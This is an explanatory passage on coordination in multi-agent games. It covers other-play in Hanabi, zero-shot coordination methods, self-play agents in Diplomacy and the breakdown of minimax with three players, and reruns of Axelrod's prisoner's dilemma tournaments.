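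*Other-play* finds that lever by relabelling the game during training. Before each game, it shuffles the names of things that are interchangeable under the rules, separately for each player. If J is the average score of two strategies played together, self-play looks for the strategy π that maximises J(π, π). Other-play maximises the average of

J(π, φ(π))

over all the possible relabellings φ. A partner that always pulls "lever 3" now lands on each of the nine equally often, so agreeing on lever 3 earns only 1/9. The 0.9 lever keeps its place under every relabelling and earns 0.9.

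In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, so other-play can relabel them differently for each player during training. If one player's blue is the other's red, a code that gives blue a special meaning stops working, and the agents have to find something else. Other-play cannot remove a code that treats all colours alike, and one agent trained with it still used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". The method also needs someone to specify which things are interchangeable.

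Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with each of two bots. With the best bot trained with both additions, the players averaged 15.75 points and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With a leading self-play bot, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. The self-play bot had scored 20.99 with separately trained agents of the same design, so its score with similar agents was a poor predictor of its score with people.

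Other-play assumes that the partner has reasoned in the same way, so it doesn't help with a partner who acts at random. If the partner pulls each of the ten levers with equal probability, a 1-point lever scores 0.10 on average and the 0.9-point lever scores 0.09.

### Recent work on unfamiliar partners

*Zero-shot coordination* means cooperating with a partner the agent has never practiced with. Several newer methods train agents with partners who play badly. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes one called E3T, which creates training partners by mixing the agent's own strategy with random play. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that adding more varied training partners alone often fails to prepare an agent for strangers. Their method blocks some of the game's situations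 during training so that the agent meets many kinds of flawed partner. They report better results with new partners, including people.

An agent can also adapt to its partner during the game. The agent in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) prepares responses to several types of Overcooked partner, infers its partner's type from their behaviour, and switches to the matching response. This improved its scores, though such an agent can confuse two types if its categories are too coarse.

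Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that other-play only prevents arbitrary conventions and does not supply a shared one. They train agents to attend to the same prominent objects in a scene, which a stranger is also likely to notice. In their experiments, this worked better with unknown partners than relabelling did.

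### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Players write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. In the *no-press* version, players cannot talk. Units can support one another's moves, but the support order must match the move exactly.

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, France against Austria, DORA scored 78% against top human players after a correction for luck. The players could practise against it as much as they liked before the 26 official games.

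Random orders would be hopeless in Diplomacy. In one position, France stands well unless Austria finds one of two sets of orders, which random choice would hit about once in a million attempts. But an opponent trained specifically against DORA, a Diplomacy program, beat it in 90.5% of games. Opponents trained this way have beaten video-game bots too.

In the seven-player game, Bakhtin and colleagues put one agent among six copies of another. Equal players would each score 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that learned from human games. The "human-start agent" also began from human games, then improved by self-play.

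| One player | Six others | Score of the one player |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did slightly worse than average among the SearchBots, while a lone SearchBot among DORAs scored close to zero. Agents from two separate DORA training runs also did badly when they played together, as the Hanabi agents did. DORA did better against DipNet, which is also human-like but weaker, scoring 22.8% among six copies of it. SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents.

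#### Why a third player breaks the guarantee

The minimax argument fails in Diplomacy, even though the game is zero-sum like chess. In a small example that shows why, A and B can each attack C in the north or in the south, and C has no move. If A and B choose the same place, they gain 1 each and C loses 2. If they choose different places, both attacks fail, A and B lose 1 each, and C gains 2.

"Both go north" and "both go south" are equilibria, because neither attacker gains by changing direction alone. Suppose A has learned to go north and B has learned to go south. Each plays its equilibrium strategy perfectly, yet both lose 1 to a player who did nothing. If B picks at random, A averages 0 instead of 1. A can guarantee itself an average of 0 by tossing a coin, but no strategy guarantees the equilibrium payoff of 1.

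In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever B loses by playing badly goes to A, but here it goes to C. The minimax guarantee also means that in two-player zero-sum games, strategies from different equilibria still form an equilibrium when combined.

Having several players does not always cause trouble in practice. Self-play methods have worked well in six-player poker, probably because poker players rarely need to match one another's moves. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes a remedy for Diplomacy, which is to penalise a program for straying too far from a model of human play. The resulting programs predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation did and played much better.

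### A random player in the prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma mixes cooperation and competition. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores more whatever the other player does, but over many rounds two players who keep cooperating score three times as many points as two who keep defecting.

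The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two computer tournaments of this repeated game around 1980. The first had 14 invited entries and a program called RANDOM, which cooperated half the time. Each match lasted 200 rounds. The winner was Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies its opponent's previous move. These rows come from the full results reprinted in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015).

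| Entry | Points against RANDOM | Average over all matches | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downing | 604 | 391 | 10th |
| Friedman | 598 | 473 | 7th |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 573 | 500 | 2nd |
| Tit for Tat | 441 | 504 | 1st |
| RANDOM | 450 | 276 | 15th |

RANDOM came last and won only one match, beating Tit for Tat by 442 points to 441. Tit for Tat can never outscore an opponent, because it defects only after the opponent has. Tit for Tat also earned fewer points against RANDOM than any other program did, including RANDOM's own copy.

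The best response to RANDOM is to defect every time, which averages (5 + 1)/2 = 3 points per round, or 600 per match. Tit for Tat copies RANDOM's moves one round late, so all four combinations of moves come up equally often and it averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round, or 450 per match. Friedman came close to 600 because RANDOM soon defects, and Friedman then defects in every later round.

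Downing, the most elaborate of these entries, estimated how its opponent responded to cooperation and to defection. Against RANDOM, it correctly found that its moves had no effect and kept defecting. But it started every match by assuming that its opponent was unresponsive, so it defected on the first two moves and provoked programs that would have cooperated. It lost far more points this way than it gained against RANDOM. With a more optimistic starting assumption, it would have won the tournament.

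Tit for Tat's victory depended on which programs entered and on the tournament's format. Rapoport and colleagues regrouped the same results into tournaments with a preliminary round and a final, and Tit for Tat won only 11% of them, compared with 30% for Tideman and Chieruzzi's program. The original code for the first tournament is lost. In a modern reconstruction on the blog Un peu de math, RANDOM again finished last, and Tit for Tat finished eighth.

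In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used the surviving code for the 63 strategies to rerun the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for Tat won 63% of the reruns, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31%. Borufsen's program plays much like Tit for Tat, but every 25 rounds it checks whether its opponent looks random or mostly defects, and if so, it starts defecting.

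Detecting a random player added little to a program's score in that tournament. Defecting against RANDOM earns 0.75 more points per round than playing Tit for Tat, but RANDOM was only one of 63 opponents, so the gain in the overall average is about 0.012. That is less than the 0.017 by which Tit for Tat finished ahead of Borufsen's program.

The ranking changed when Knight and colleagues reversed 1% of all moves at random. If two copies of Tit for Tat are cooperating and one move is reversed, they take turns defecting and average 2.5 points each instead of 3, until another error changes the pattern. In a long enough match, all four combinations of moves become equally common and each player averages 2.25, the same as Tit for Tat gets against RANDOM. Borufsen's program can escape such cycles, and it finished ahead of Tit for Tat in the noisy tournament. Knight and colleagues also ran a tournament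 of 272 strategies without noise, where Borufsen's program came 16th, the highest of the original entries. Learning algorithms had produced 11 of the 15 strategies above it, and the leaders cooperated with one another while apparently exploiting weaker players.
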